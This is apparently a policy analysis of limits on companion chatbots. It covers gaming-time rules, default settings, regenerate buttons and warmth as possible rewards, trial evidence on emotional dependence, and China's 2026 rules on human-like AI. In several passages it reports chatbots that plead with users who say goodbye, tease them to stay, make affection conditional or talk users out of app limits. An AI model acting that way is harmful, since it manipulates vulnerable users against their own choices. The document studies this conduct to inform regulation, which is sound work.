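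In November 2019 China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Game companies had to enforce the limits.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested China's 2019 playtime rule using about seven billion hours of play recorded by the game-software company Unity. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of accounts that played that much in an average week rose from 0.77% in the eleven weeks before the rule to 0.88% in the eleven weeks after it. Average play per account also rose slightly, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. The 2021 rule produced no visible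 drop either.

This large study doesn't quite show that the limits failed, because its figures cover accounts of all ages and the rule applied only to minors. Before looking at the data, the researchers had decided to treat only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play as meaningful. Even if the rule had stopped every minor from playing heavily, the overall rate would have halved only if minors made up half of all heavy players. A smaller effect on children could be masked by an increase among adults, and heavy play did rise by similar or larger amounts over the same weeks in several countries without such a rule. The study does rule out a large fall in heavy gaming across the whole market. The data would look much the same if many minors had logged in with a parent's account.

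A small study of the children themselves found more favorable results. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural Chinese adolescents for a year from September 2021. Among those who started above the cut-off on a smartphone addiction scale, reported play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week, and the average addiction score fell below the cut-off. Some of that fall is expected, because people picked for an unusually high score tend to score lower the next time. But this can't explain all of it, because averages also fell across the whole sample, from about 27 to 24 on the addiction scale and from about 3 to 2.5 hours of play a week.

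But these are children's own reports of how well they followed the rule, and there was no comparison group of children it didn't cover. Many played on a relative's phone, and Yang and colleagues describe ways around the limits, such as using a parent's identity card or having a family member pass the facial recognition check. They also note that minors tend to spend the freed time on short videos.

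Results in other countries are no more encouraging. South Korea banned children under 16 from online games after midnight in 2011 and repealed the law ten years later. In Japan, Kagawa Prefecture adopted an ordinance on gaming time in 2020. The prefectural government reported only a slight decline in signs of dependence, according to Kobayashi, Sasaki and Shimizu (2026) in *Gaming disorder prevention among adolescents in Japan*.

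A chatbot provider could enforce a time limit with the same software a game company uses, and users could get around it in the same way, by borrowing accounts. Limits on chatbots would also create problems that limits on games do not. A teenager may use one assistant for both homework and comfort, so a limit on the account would restrict both, and limiting only the comfort would require software that classifies each conversation. A cutoff at a set hour may interrupt someone who is describing how badly they want to hurt themselves. A reminder, such as the one China requires after two hours with a human-like chatbot, avoids that danger but leaves the user free to carry on.

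### Defaults and off switches for app features

Lawmakers can also leave a feature legal but regulate its settings. They can require an off switch, or require that the feature stay off until the user turns it on. California's law on personalized feeds for minors relies on defaults that parents can change. A leaked European draft would similarly turn loot boxes off by default for minors, according to CriticalPixel's *EU Draft Would Switch Off Loot Boxes for Minors* (2026).

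*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) recommends user settings rather than bans for features that aim mainly at engagement and carry a risk of compulsive use, because many people enjoy these features without harm. Companies would have to make the settings easy to find, make the default safe, and make changing it slightly inconvenient. Users could set limits on activity, spending and notifications once for the whole phone, and every app would have to respect them. Apple, Snapchat, Tencent and TikTok were among the companies that supported the project. They had no say over its conclusions, but they would presumably rather offer settings than remove features.

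The effect of a default time limit depends on how hard it is to override. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of an hour a day, which they could bypass by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that National Public Radio reported in 2024, the company's tests found that average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. This was one company's test of a very weak default, and a limit that only a parent could lift might have reduced use much more. But TikTok's limit would have satisfied a law that only required a time limit to be on by default.

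Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, think regulating features one at a time fails to address the underlying problem, a business model that earns money by taking users' time. They see infinite scroll and autoplay as symptoms of that model, and they expect a company that loses one such feature to design another. They would ban designs that systematically put the provider's commercial interests ahead of the user's autonomy, and would make companies prove that their designs are fair. This would cover features nobody has invented yet, but it would give engineers much less guidance. Engineers can implement "notifications off by default" directly, but courts would have to decide what "do not subject users to commercial interests" requires.

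Feature settings transfer to companion apps almost unchanged. Providers can keep notifications, streaks and relationship levels, such as those Grok's companions came with, off until the user asks for them. They can also add switches for features that games don't have, such as memory of earlier conversations, messages that the chatbot sends first, and romantic role-play. An inspector can check all these settings on a new account, but confirming that the romantic setting is off doesn't establish what the chatbot will say, because that depends on how well the model follows the instruction behind the switch.

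### Is regenerating a reply like pulling a lever?

Many chatbots have a button that discards the latest reply and generates another. If each new reply has the same chance p of pleasing the user, it takes an average of 1/p presses to get one they like, as with wins on a slot machine. The button therefore fits the definition of a variable-ratio schedule.

A gambler who wins usually spins again, but a chatbot user who gets a reply they like has no reason to regenerate it and carries on with the conversation. Regenerating is therefore more like flicking through channels until something good is on. Chai's thirty-day test also suggests this, because favoring replies that users would *not* regenerate raised retention. If pressing the button were what kept people on the app, giving them fewer reasons to press it should have driven some away.

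That result is an average over new users, so a minority could still be regenerating replies compulsively. A provider could check its logs for heavy users who keep regenerating after they have saved or praised a reply. That behavior would be much more like gambling than like looking for a usable answer.

How the company charges for presses matters more than the button itself. On a flat subscription, the company gains nothing from extra presses. If users pay a credit per press, the company earns more when its chatbot is worse, because lowering p from one half to one quarter doubles the average number of presses, from two to four. A user who pays per press is buying a random item in the hope of a good one, so the rules for loot boxes fit directly.

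### Unpredictable affection and constant warmth

The second comparison is between a chatbot's messages and a slot machine's payouts. A companion chatbot that sends affectionate messages at unpredictable times might keep people typing, just as unpredictable payouts keep people gambling. An early version of California's companion chatbot bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards, but legislators deleted the clause.

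Sampled replies are always somewhat unpredictable, but a variable reward schedule also needs the reward to be scarce. If 95% of a companion's replies are affectionate, the user waits an average of 1.05 messages for affection and gets it almost every time. If only one reply in ten is affectionate, the average wait is ten messages, and the comparison to a variable schedule becomes plausible. Anyone who calls affection a variable reward should therefore first count how often it comes. They would then need to compare two versions of the same companion, equally affectionate overall but one steady and one erratic, to see which is harder to leave. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the teaser was a single cliffhanger rather than a schedule of rewards, so the experiment does not settle the question.

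A persona written to be moody, or to show warmth only occasionally, could well meet the definition. Ordinary companion apps seem to work the opposite way. They are available at any hour, mirror the user's feelings and never act tired or annoyed. On this view, people become attached because the warmth is constant, and someone opens the app after a bad day because they know how it will respond. The users who protested the loss of GPT-4o wanted back a personality they had come to rely on.

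This objection removes much of the appeal of the gambling comparison. Publishing odds and banning random rewards both target uncertainty, so they would not change a chatbot that is steadily affectionate. A slot machine can also work without its false celebrations, but users come to a companion chatbot for its warmth, so a rule that removed the warmth would remove the product.

The link to gambling is uncertain even for loot boxes, which resemble gambling far more closely than companion chatbots do. Studies in Western countries have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes report more gambling problems. The Chinese survey by Xiao and colleagues found no such correlation among the 87 respondents who had gambled in the past year, but that sample is too small to settle the question.

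The objection doesn't apply to rules that work regardless of whether rewards are uncertain. A spending cap limits losses whatever the reason for the spending, and switching off notifications removes a prompt to return whether the user expects a surprise or the usual kindness. The objection also suggests looking for problems at the points in a conversation where the chatbot's warmth becomes conditional, as it did at many of the farewells in the audit. If the chatbot is affectionate only as long as the user stays, it is rewarding the user for staying, and it makes little difference whether that reward is predictable.

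### Which rules bind the app and which bind the model

Rules on notifications, streaks, paid random content, spending and session timers apply to the app, so an inspector can check compliance without judging the chatbot's replies. Experience with loot-box rules suggests that these rules will work only as well as regulators enforce them, and that the law should specify format as well as content. If the law requires an off switch but doesn't say where to put it, companies may make it hard to find, as game companies in China did with loot-box odds.

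Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can undermine these rules by what it says. For example, after the app shows a two-hour reminder, the character might say that it was hoping for a little longer. If notifications are off, it might ask why the user never wants to hear from it. In both cases the app has complied, but the model has undone much of the benefit. Each limit in the app therefore needs a matching behavioral constraint against the model arguing with the limit or making the user feel bad for keeping to it.

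Only changes to the model can limit a chatbot's pressure on users who say goodbye, its claims to need them, and affection that depends on their staying. Gambling law has one useful precedent, the British ban on celebrating losses as wins. Under this rule, a slot game must not celebrate a payout that is no larger than the stake. Software can detect such a payout on every spin, the forbidden response is recognizable, and nobody has to decide whether the player is addicted. An independent laboratory tests new slot games before they go on sale and can check this rule along with the others.

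A farewell rule could have the same form: when a user has said they are leaving, the reply must not express hurt, ask them to stay or hold something back to delay them. A farewell is a little harder to detect than a payout, but an engineer could train a chatbot on this rule and an auditor could count violations. Constant warmth is harder to define in a rule because no single warm reply is equivalent to a slot machine celebrating a loss, and the same message may comfort one user and deepen another's dependence. A limit on warmth would have to refer to the user's life over weeks or months. Under the rules on slots, loot boxes and feeds, a machine's instructions have never had to include such a condition.

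## Emotional reliance: what would a limit be a limit on?

Anyone writing a condition about a user's life into a chatbot's instructions must first decide what would count as something going wrong in that life. Research offers limited help with this. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used "reliance", "dependence", "addiction" and "compulsive use" more or less interchangeably. One of the 2025 papers treats AI dependence as a form of behavioral addiction, while another from the same year calls dependence milder than addiction. Three treat dependence and overreliance as synonyms and define neither. A lawmaker who cited this literature to support a limit on "dependence" might be citing evidence about students who let ChatGPT do their coursework.

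### Five notions and how to tell them apart

People debating companion chatbots conflate at least five things. Each has its own test and can occur with few or none of the others.

| Notion | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Does the person use the chatbot much more than most users do? | A man writes detective stories with a chatbot for four hours a day and would switch to a better one tomorrow |
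| Attachment | Would the person mind if an equally good chatbot replaced this one? | A woman chats on Sundays with a character she invented years ago and would be sad to lose it |
| Emotional reliance | Does the person regularly turn to it for comfort, closeness or reassurance? | A patient uses whichever chatbot is handy to calm down between therapy sessions |
| Emotional dependence | Does the person struggle to cut down, and does the reliance harm their life? | A teenager talks to a character for ten minutes a night in secret, has tried to stop, and lies awake without it |
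| Displacement | Does the chatbot take time or confidences that would otherwise go to people? | An office worker asks a chatbot what she used to ask her colleagues |

Dependence on a chatbot always includes reliance, but it doesn't require long hours or affection. In judging whether a teenager is dependent, it matters more whether they can skip a night with the chatbot, and whether they have stopped telling their friends things, than whether they keep their use secret. Teenagers also hide diaries, so secrecy is not part of the test.

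A housebound widow might talk to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening. She is fond of it and relies on it, but it doesn't displace anyone, because she has no visitors. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* draws on power-dependence theory, which holds that a person depends more on a source of companionship when they have fewer alternatives. In that sense she is very dependent, although there may be nothing wrong with how she uses the chatbot. A limit on the chatbot would not bring her more visitors, which would be the obvious remedy.

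Attachment by itself is also a poor sign of harm. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey that linked attachment to chatbots with both higher wellbeing and a less clear sense of self.

### What questionnaires and transcripts measure

Psychologists have written several questionnaires to measure dependence. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 20 items in four groups: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impacts. Uncontrollability and negative impacts are close to the definition of dependence in the table. But mood modification, taken alone, could describe anyone who feels better after a chat. Another scale, from *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), counts agreement with "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" toward emotional dependence.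 The widow and many contented users would agree with that statement.

Even a good scale does not determine how much reliance is too much. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-item scale with no clinical cut-off. Researchers can use it to rank people, but a regulator who wanted a threshold would have to choose one.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. It defines overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy, and it looked for 14 signs of it. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories, while visible harm connected with the chatbot appeared in 10.5%.

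The two most common signs were sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, both of which sound more like attachment than overreliance. Of 1,711 coded instances, only one showed compulsive return to the chatbot, and five showed a user who felt no need to talk to other people. The signs closest to dependence are rare in transcripts probably because most of the evidence is outside the conversation. For example, someone who deletes the app and reinstalls it the next day may never mention it to the chatbot.

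### What randomized trials have found

The best-known study of chatbots and emotional dependence compares groups assigned at random, and also compares people by how much time they chose to spend with the chatbot. Researchers can attribute differences between the random groups to what each group received. They cannot attribute differences between heavy and light users to the time spent, because a bad month may make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot.

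*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, and measured loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use. The first version of the paper reported small differences between the conditions, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects of the conditions.

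The study did find that people who chose to talk longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. In the first version, the link was steepest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people better or worse off.

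A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), analyzed ordinary ChatGPT use. ZME Science reports that the analysis covered over 40 million interactions and more than 4,000 surveyed users. Emotional conversations were concentrated among a small group of heavy users. Very heavy users, such as the top tenth, showed more signs of dependence and reported less socializing. OpenAI describes the link between long daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation.

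*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later reported whether participants in the same trial would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% over the month and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, they probably caused the difference. But these are stated preferences, and someone who says they prefer an AI may still discuss personal issues with other people.

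Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested companionship more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers changed the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Each participant got one of five strengths, from −1 to +1. At positive strengths, the model joked, described feelings and showed an interest in the relationship, while at negative strengths it was formal and distant.

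The researchers wanted to know whether wanting and liking would diverge. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the urge to have more of it. In addiction, people can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy much.

Participants' greater liking for the warm models faded over time. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Wanting, measured mainly by sadness when conversations ended, was more persistent. This sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm models and grew over the month. People who had used the warm models also expressed 5.8 points more interest in seeking AI companionship. Yet the warm models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the margins of error rule out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard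 deviation.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but wanted it more. When people were given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person in every 23 showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more in every 11.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, but weaker evidence about dependence. Sadness grew only slightly faster with the warm models (p = 0.045). Much of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and they may simply have been sorry it was ending. The researchers call the combination of less liking and more wanting a sign of "dependency formation", but they did not test whether anyone had trouble stopping.

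Attachment also didn't rise steadily with warmth. It peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the chatbot seemed to put people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. A rule that banned only extreme warmth would therefore still let companies choose the level that produces the most attachment.

In another trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal problems for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. This comparison shows an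 effect of sycophancy, but it doesn't show that a sycophantic chatbot is worse than none.

### Loneliness and time with other people

Chatting with a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues report that it did so about as well as talking to a person, while watching YouTube or doing nothing did not help. Over a week of use, loneliness fell most on the first day. People seemed to feel less lonely mainly because they felt heard.

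Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a short journal entry every day. Texting a student reduced loneliness by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared 21 days of a companion chatbot with 21 days of word games among 183 people. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the result as no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games proved more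 habit-forming than the companion.

These results are compatible, because a companion may make someone feel better every evening without making them less lonely in general. For the widow, that relief may be worth having, and she doesn't have a campus full of potential friends to turn to instead.

Two studies from 2026 followed people for about a year, but neither assigned anyone to use a chatbot, so both show only correlations. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries, 2,149 of them according to PsyPost. People who used chatbots more for company later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict later connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution in interpreting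 these results.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Heavier social use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. But people who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. This indirect association was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. It also rests on answers from the same survey, so we can't tell which came first. Someone might turn to Character.AI because their friends have moved away.

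Stanford University (2026) reports that intense use was most strongly linked to low wellbeing among people with small social networks who came for companionship. Companion chatbots may harm isolated people most, or the people who seek them out may already be the unhappiest.

The strongest causal evidence that AI use displaces human contact comes from people who mostly weren't using it for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either two weeks or one day, and blocked the websites in their browsers. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw people in person more often. Two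 weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI.

The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison. If the result holds, displacement doesn't require emotional reliance, and a limit on companionship alone would miss some of that displacement.

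### Five possible criteria for harm

Time spent is the easiest criterion to apply because providers already log it, but in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, daily hours of use did not predict who would become less lonely by stopping. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more from stopping. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use may be casual enjoyment for one person and the main way of coping for another. A cut-off based on rank would be worse still, because it would always flag the same share of users, such as the heaviest tenth, however well they were doing.

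Loss of control comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by addiction, but it shows only when someone tries to cut down, so a person who has never tried will seem fine. The chatbot can also affect whether the attempt succeeds. If a user says goodnight and then stays for twenty minutes because the character pleads, the problem may be the pleading rather than the user's self-control.

Using reduced human contact as the criterion assumes the contact was good. A teenager whose parents ridicule them may be right to confide elsewhere, and the widow has no contact to lose. Counting hours can also miss a change in quality. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed it slightly less.

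Users' distress at losing access is easy to observe after a shutdown. Nguyen and colleagues recount that when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. But people also grieve for friends and dogs, and we don't conclude that they should have avoided them. The harm from the closure is a reason to regulate how companies close such services, but it doesn't show that users would have been better off without the app.

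The last criterion is whether the person would endorse the reliance if they knew its effects and thought about it calmly. It gives sensible results for the patient between therapy sessions, who would probably say yes, and the teenager who has tried to stop, who would say no. The best objection is that the product may have shaped the person's answer. People also come to accept what they can't change, so the widow may endorse her companion only because nobody visits. Asking whether she would keep it if a neighbor offered to come round in the evenings would reveal more. Her chat logs don't contain the answer to that, so someone would have to ask her.

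None of these is enough alone. The most defensible combination is loss of control together with a harm the person recognizes, such as lost sleep or a neglected friendship. This combination matches the definition of dependence and does not apply to most contented users.

### The argument from autonomy

Many adults who love a chatbot would say that this is nobody else's business. Their argument has five premises:

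1. Competent adults may choose their own attachments, including ones that others find foolish or that may hurt them.
2. Becoming attached to a chatbot is such a choice.
3. A limit on emotional reliance stops adults from acting on that choice, for their own good.
4. The state may override a competent adult's choice for their own good only if there is strong evidence of serious harm, if at all.
5. There is no such evidence for most adults.

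It follows that a general limit on adults' emotional reliance is unjustified paternalism. The first premise and the strictest reading of the fourth have a long history in liberal thought, most famously in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The fifth is fairly well supported. In the trials, average effects on loneliness and wellbeing were small or undetectable, and the more worrying correlations have other plausible explanations. Average effects can hide serious harm to a few people, but that would justify protecting those few rather than limiting everyone.

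One reply to the second and third premises concerns manipulation. Chen and Hiniker describe companions that made their love conditional on the user's investment in the relationship. One constantly asked a user to reassure it of her love. Another, talking to a user whose parents had not supported her going to a concert, said they might not understand how precious such an experience was to her. An attachment that grows out of this treatment is less clearly a free choice. Banning the treatment also restricts the company, not the user, much as a law against fraud does not restrict buyers.

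A defender of autonomy can answer that some people want a jealous or needy character and know exactly what they are asking for. That seems right, and a rule could allow such characters if they drop the act as soon as the user sincerely asks to leave or to be left alone. The condition is needed because users who agree to a story about a possessive lover haven't agreed to let the chatbot keep them from going to bed.

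The reply about minors is simpler, because the first premise covers only competent adults, and Mill explicitly left children out. Stricter limits for minors therefore need less evidence. But, as with loot boxes, a provider that can't check ages must either apply the stricter limits to adults too or leave children unprotected.

The third reply is that the product shapes what people want. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot made people more interested in AI companionship, so a company that cites its users' preferences may be citing preferences that it produced. First impressions aren't a safe guide either. When 500 people briefly tried three chatbots in another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, mostly because it made them feel understood. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) therefore argues that developers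 should ask whether a relationship supports the user's autonomy, competence and relatedness, while recognizing that the relationship also changes the user's preferences.

If the objection in this reply is only that companions shape what users want, it also applies to friends, novels and spouses. A change in what someone wants should be judged by how it came about and whether the person would still accept it after learning how. Suppose a provider told users that it has their companion say "I'm lonely" because the line raises renewals. Users who still wanted the line would have a strong claim to keep it. The reply therefore gives much more support to telling people what a design is for and letting them try the alternatives than to banning attachment.

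Together, the replies justify limits on what a provider does to create or prolong reliance, but not on how much an adult may feel for a chatbot or how long they may spend with it each evening.

### What a workable limit needs

A workable limit should apply first to the chatbot's conduct, for example by barring it from pressing users to stay when they try to leave. The same rule could protect users who want to cut down or confide in someone else. The widow could keep her evenings with the chatbot, and the patient could still use it to calm down between sessions. The teenager would at least not meet resistance when trying to stop.

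Some dependence will develop without any such conduct, simply because the chatbot is kind and always available. A limit meant to cover this dependence must be based on signs other than time spent, such as a user mentioning that they failed to cut down or canceled plans to keep chatting. The provider must also track such signs over weeks. This reduces users' privacy, since a provider can notice that a teenager has stopped mentioning friends only if it keeps and analyzes the teenager's conversations.

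The limit needs a measure for groups as well as individuals. If the result from Kirk and colleagues held for a million users, about 43,000 more people would want the chatbot more while liking it less with a warm model than with a cold one. Nobody could identify them, because many others would have shown the same pattern with the cold model. Only a comparison between randomly chosen groups can reveal this kind of harm, so any limit on outcomes has to apply to versions of the product. Someone must also decide how large a difference is acceptable, since the existing scales don't include a threshold.

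Finally, the response to a warning sign has to be harmless when the warning is wrong. Suppose 2% of users are dependent, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 18 who are dependent and 98 who are not. Locking the flagged accounts or making the companion suddenly cold would mostly punish people with no problem, and might distress the dependent users most. Asking how things are going, or whether the user would like help cutting down, could help some of the 18 and would barely inconvenience the 98.

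## China: rules on the purpose and use of human-like chatbots

In China, a company may not make emotional dependence an aim of its chatbot, and it must respond when it notices that a user has become too dependent. Both rules come from the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other government bodies published on April 10, 2026. The measures took effect on July 15. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, contains all 32 articles.

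The regulator (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) released a draft for comment on December 27, 2025. The final text requires companies to do less monitoring of users than the draft did, but it bans more kinds of conduct.

### Which chatbots the Measures cover

The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the Chinese public "sustained" emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools, as long as these don't involve such interaction. The draft had neither the word "sustained" nor the exclusions. Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft's definition could have covered nearly every public chatbot, because most will discuss feelings if the user wants to.

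The final text doesn't define "sustained". The rules clearly cover a character that someone talks to every evening as a partner, but a general assistant that someone gradually starts confiding in is a harder case. In 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a Chinese news report, the law professor Zhang Linghan says that a company would break the rules if, for example, it quietly added "emotional memory" to a work tool and so turned it into a companion. But an assistant can also become a companion without any new feature, because of what the user tells it.

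According to Singer and Sheehan, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a more precise test for the draft. It has three criteria: the system actively recognizes emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". A conversation that meets any two would count as emotional interaction. The first two are hard to check in a language model, which may respond to sadness without a separate component for detecting it. The test could also disadvantage cautious companies, since one that added an emotion detector to protect its users would already meet the first criterion.

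### What changed between the draft and the final text

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Dependence may not be a "design goal" | Dependence may not be a "service goal" | Kept, reworded |
| Inducing dependence | No separate ban, but a ban on services that damage social relationships | Ban on over-catering to users and inducing dependence | Added |
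| Measuring dependence | Provider must assess users' emotions and level of dependence | Provider must be able to warn of over-dependence | Softened |
| Response to signs of addiction | "Necessary measures" to intervene, and a pop-up | A prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that the content is AI-generated | Softened |
| Two hours of continuous use | Pop-up telling the user to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours | Softened, but repeated |
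| Leaving | Companionship services must stop on request | All covered services must stop, and may not prolong the conversation | Strengthened |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; other services need consent for under-14s | Stricter on intimacy, looser on consent |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings | Softened |
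| Training on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information | Softened |
| Fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan | Added |

Article 10's new wording on aims bars providers from making it a service goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) gives the Chinese term for "service goal". The final text also replaced "design" with "deployment" in the article's requirements on safety measures. This could matter for a company that rents another firm's model, because it may have designed very little but still decides what its service is for.

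Article 8's ban on inducing dependence is seriously ambiguous. The Chinese clause, reproduced in 郭 (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists over-catering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, then adds damage to users' real relationships after a comma. The Japanese translation treats that damage as part of the violation. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* puts an "or" before it, which makes it a separate violation. If the Japanese reading is right, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot harmed a real relationship. A chatbot could then make a housebound widow with no visitors dependent on it without breaking this clause, because she has no real relationships for it to damage.

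### Detection, reminders and goodbyes

The draft required providers to recognize users' states and assess their emotions and level of dependence. The final text requires them only to identify "safety risks" promptly. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must offer comfort and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly threatens suicide or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final text drops the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user speaks explicitly of suicide.

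Article 18 requires providers to remind users who seem dependent that the replies come from an AI. The reminder does little harm if the provider has misjudged the user, but it probably won't help many people who are dependent. 中国新闻周刊's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman whose AI lover suggested crayfish for lunch a week after she had mentioned loving it. She was delighted and said a living person might not have remembered. She already knew it was an AI, and its good memory was part of the attraction.

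The two-hour reminder is much easier to build and test. It applies to every user, dependent or not, and the provider may deliver it as a pop-up or in the conversation itself. In conversation, the character could remark fondly on how quickly two hours have passed, which would arguably comply while encouraging the user to stay. A teenager who talks to a character for ten minutes a night would never see the reminder, and the Measures don't specify how long a break must be to reset the two-hour count.

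Article 19 comes closest to a behavioral constraint that engineers could train on. When a user asks to leave, whether through the window controls, by voice or with a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. This should rule out the guilt-inducing farewells and "one more thing" teasers that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. It is unclear whether "goodnight" counts as a request to leave, because the text doesn't list keywords. A provider could recognize only the word "exit" and treat everything else as conversation. A standard that listed ordinary farewells would close this gap, and an auditor could test compliance by sending the chatbot a few hundred goodbyes.

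### Minors and personal data

Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or another "virtual intimate relationship". They need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a minor mode, which must offer time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

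A ban on characters labeled "boyfriend" is easy to check, but it does not clearly cover a best-friend character who says "I love you" every night. Age checks are a more immediate problem. A month after the Measures took effect, 新京报's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) described a ninth-grade student who had four accounts on one companion app, three of them registered as adult accounts. On those three, the app showed her mostly romantic plots, set no time limit and let her keep several AI characters, while on the minor account it steered her toward friendship. As with China's gaming limits, the rule works only if the company knows who is using the account.

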